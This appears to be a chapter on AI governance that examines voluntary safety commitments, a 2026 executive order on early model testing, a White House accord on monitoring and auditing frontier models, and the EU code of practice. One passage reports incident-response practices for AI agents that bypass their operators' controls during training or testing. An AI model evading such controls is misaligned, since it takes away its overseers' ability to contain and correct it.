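In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is stricter than anything in the American laws now in force, but each company chose its own thresholds.

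*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve of the companies had published by then. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The study did not test whether companies followed their frameworks.

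In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

The commitment to publish a framework has since become law in California. The promise to stop is still voluntary, and Anthropic dropped its version in February 2026 without legal consequence.

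### Reading an executive order

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is a good text to practice on because it contains legal duties that are easy to mistake for duties on AI companies. The same steps work for any declaration.

Summaries often get details wrong, so it helps to check the official text. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) wrote in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release. In an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, Gao (2026) wrote that the White House requires developers to provide the 30-day window, but also stressed that the scheme is formally voluntary.

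The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the government's access period of up to 30 days before the planned release of a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that this puts government access at an earlier stage. If partners then tested the model for two months, officials could see it three months before the public did. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a single day's access would also satisfy it.

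Readers can tell whether a commitment is binding partly from its verbs. "Shall" usually creates a duty, "may" gives permission, and "intends" or "aims" describes a plan. The reader also has to check each verb's subject.

| Words in the order | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" develop a classified benchmark and design a framework | Federal agencies | A duty |
| "would be able to" provide access to models | AI developers | An option |
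| "shall prioritize the enforcement" of computer-crime laws | Attorney General | A duty, with penalties that come from older statutes |
| "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing | Anyone reading the order | A limit on what the section permits |

The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives", which bind only civilian federal agencies, and only in how they protect their own computers.

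The order is addressed to officials and calls for early testing of "covered frontier models", a term it does not define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't work out the answer from a public rule, as it could if the threshold were based on training compute.

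The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce the benchmark and the framework, but it set no deadline for developers. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that wanted its model tested could not have sued if the agencies had missed their deadline. Only the president could have disciplined them. All of the work is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order relies on existing money. For example, the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

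This order cannot be enforced against a developer, because a company that declines to take part has not breached anything. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days later was based on export law, so it did not enforce the order.

That letter also did not violate the order's clause on licensing. The clause provides only that "this section" does not authorize a mandatory license, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export law. The order therefore does not guarantee that a developer will never need a license.

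Earlier drafts of a text can show how much a government was prepared to ask for. Daily and colleagues cite a Politico report that a May draft provided for a 90-day review, which was also voluntary. The White House withdrew the draft after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged Trump to reconsider.

### A framework without a public text

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework due under the order was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

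Representatives of more than ten companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day. Gao reports that participants were still debating whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the text was. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, officials said they would not ask for tests of models with published weights for now, although early testing matters most for these models.

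The secrecy has drawbacks even for a voluntary scheme. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported discontent among developers outside the largest companies. Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret. But they argue that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see the text before it writes a law. The White House had not released the framework a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

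Secrecy would also be a legal obstacle if officials tried to make the framework compulsory. Under American law, an agency generally can't penalize someone under a rule it was required to publish in the Federal Register but didn't, unless the person had actual notice of it. The companies at the meeting might have had such notice, but a start-up that wasn't invited would not.

The government published its next set of recommendations in October, and they were also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government of the incident, but they don't oblige developers to report.

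### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors. ANI (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

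Of the voluntary promises, placing an evaluator inside the company could do most to improve detection. The evaluator could see a model months before release, including one that the company never plans to release. An evaluator with access to training records who can warn the public is far more useful than one who sees selected results and needs the company's permission to speak. Even a good contract would give rights mainly to the evaluator and the company, who could agree to change it. A regulator could enforce the arrangement only if a law required it.

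The White House accord of September 29 covers more companies. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, recount. It describes four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

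The accord's wording is firmer than the 2023 wording. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as "committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. The accord adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but it doesn't commit anyone to support a bill. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

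The accord also leaves most of the details to the companies. It names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor could spend six months attacking its models while another's spent a week reading its safety documents, and both companies could say they had complied. Companies can also stay out. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

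On December 3, officials and the companies agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and "committed" to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The language on the board committee was weaker. Each company "will aim to" have it meet by January 31 to review compliance.

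The dates make the accord easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. But a company without an auditor by then will face no fine, and one that misses the date for its board meeting may not even have broken its commitment.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' plan to meet regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute requiring the standards could protect companies from such claims, but a presidential signature on a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law.

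### How the EU code gained legal backing

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most capable models. Most leading Western developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

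The AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whether or not it signed the code. Until formal technical standards exist, a developer can rely on the code to show that it has met these duties. A developer that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way. The Commission has warned that developers outside the code may receive more requests for information, because it will know less about how they work.

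The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and provides the penalty for failing to do so, but the phrase is open to interpretation. The code sets specific deadlines for a first report: two days if a developer's model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a theft of weights, and ten for a death.

A company can't be fined just for departing from the code, because it may have met the Act's duty in another way. But a signatory that waited three weeks to report stolen weights would struggle to argue that it had reported them without undue delay, because it had accepted a five-day limit. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

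A formal request for information is likely to be the first step in any enforcement case. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and name the possible fines. A developer that ignores the request or sends a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety duties, even if its model is safe. An informal email from the same officials carries no such risk. The Commission does not have to publicize its requests, so a lack of news about them is weak evidence that it has been inactive.

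The White House accord could gain legal backing in the same way. Congress could pass a short law requiring companies to control catastrophic risks and let them comply by following an approved code. This would require a regulator with the power to reject a weak code, since companies could otherwise set their own legal obligations.

### Records that can settle the matter

No single register covers every measure, and each record can mislead if read alone.

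| Record | What to look for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register | The effective date, then any later notice that changes or suspends the rule | Private letters to one company |
| Congress.gov | A public law number | Whether an agency will use the new power |
| State legislature websites | The signed act and the date each duty begins | A later court order against the law |
| EU Official Journal | The adopted regulation and its amendments | Most requests for information |
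| License statistics | Applications, approvals and refusals | How many licensed goods the exporter shipped |
| Penalty notices | A named company, the rule it broke and the amount | Breaches that nobody found |

People often mistake a bill's passage in one chamber of Congress for enactment. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House easily, but it had no legal force in early December because the Senate had not passed it. The bill's page on Congress.gov shows its status.

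Export controls are the hardest to follow through public records. American law generally keeps individual license applications confidential, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't publish its "is informed" letters. Readers have to rely on company filings to investors, testimony to Congress and leaks, which tend to reveal disputes more than routine approvals.

### Three misleading signs

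A signing ceremony or summit that produces no text can make an agreement look settled when the parties still disagree about its content, as the Shenzhen understanding on military AI shows. A signed text is better evidence, but it can still carry no penalty, as with the White House accord that six companies signed.

Text that is never enforced can be just as misleading. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS told its staff not to apply it.

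New York City's law on hiring software shows that compliance with an audit requirement can be hard to check. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have had to publish an independent audit for bias. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law applies only to tools that strongly influence a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing broke the law or was exempt. Illinois's audits of frontier developers should be easier to check, since only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered.

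The third sign is a **strict rule that licenses or exemptions make ineffective**. Exporting an H200 to China still requires a license, as it did before January 2026, but the policy has changed and officials now approve sales they would once have refused.

Counting licenses can also mislead in the other direction. One license may cover ten chips or 100,000, and approved chips may never arrive, as happened when Beijing blocked the H200. To judge how strict a rule is in practice, a reader needs to know the quantity approved, the quantity shipped and roughly how many companies never applied because they expected a refusal.

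### Can a voluntary scheme bind in practice?

The best argument against such a strictly legal test is that companies may have no real choice about a voluntary scheme. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House had built a "soft compliance system". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security.

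The events of June support this view. Two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. But the pressure on OpenAI came from a binding power that officials had just used. The request might have achieved much less without the threat of an export order, and a future administration might not be willing to make that threat.

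Procurement also puts pressure on developers that want government business to cooperate with government tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that participation may become an industry norm. A foreign developer might not feel this pressure at all.

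**Liability** can give a promise some legal force after harm occurs. American courts treat industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If a model caused a disaster and its developer was the only large company without an outside auditor, plaintiffs could cite that as evidence of negligence. But following custom is not always a defense, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios.

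A false public statement is riskier still. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 without a fine but under a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor could face an FTC case or a shareholder lawsuit. A company that said it would "aim to" hold a board meeting and then did not would be much safer. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that oversees the administration's voluntary approach.

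Fear of legislation is probably the strongest motive for the companies that signed the accord. With several bills in Congress and a new majority arriving in January, they have a reason to show that self-policing works. That fear may make them keep their promises for a while, but it also gives them a reason to promise only what they can easily deliver, and it will weaken if the bills fail.

When a company complies with a voluntary scheme, it is therefore hard to tell whether it was pressured or wanted to do the same thing anyway. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that openly refused a costly request, such as to delay a profitable release by a month. If officials did nothing, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as in law. If they responded with an export order or canceled the developer's contracts, the developer would be effectively bound, but by powers that Congress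 created for other purposes and without a public standard that its competitors could read.
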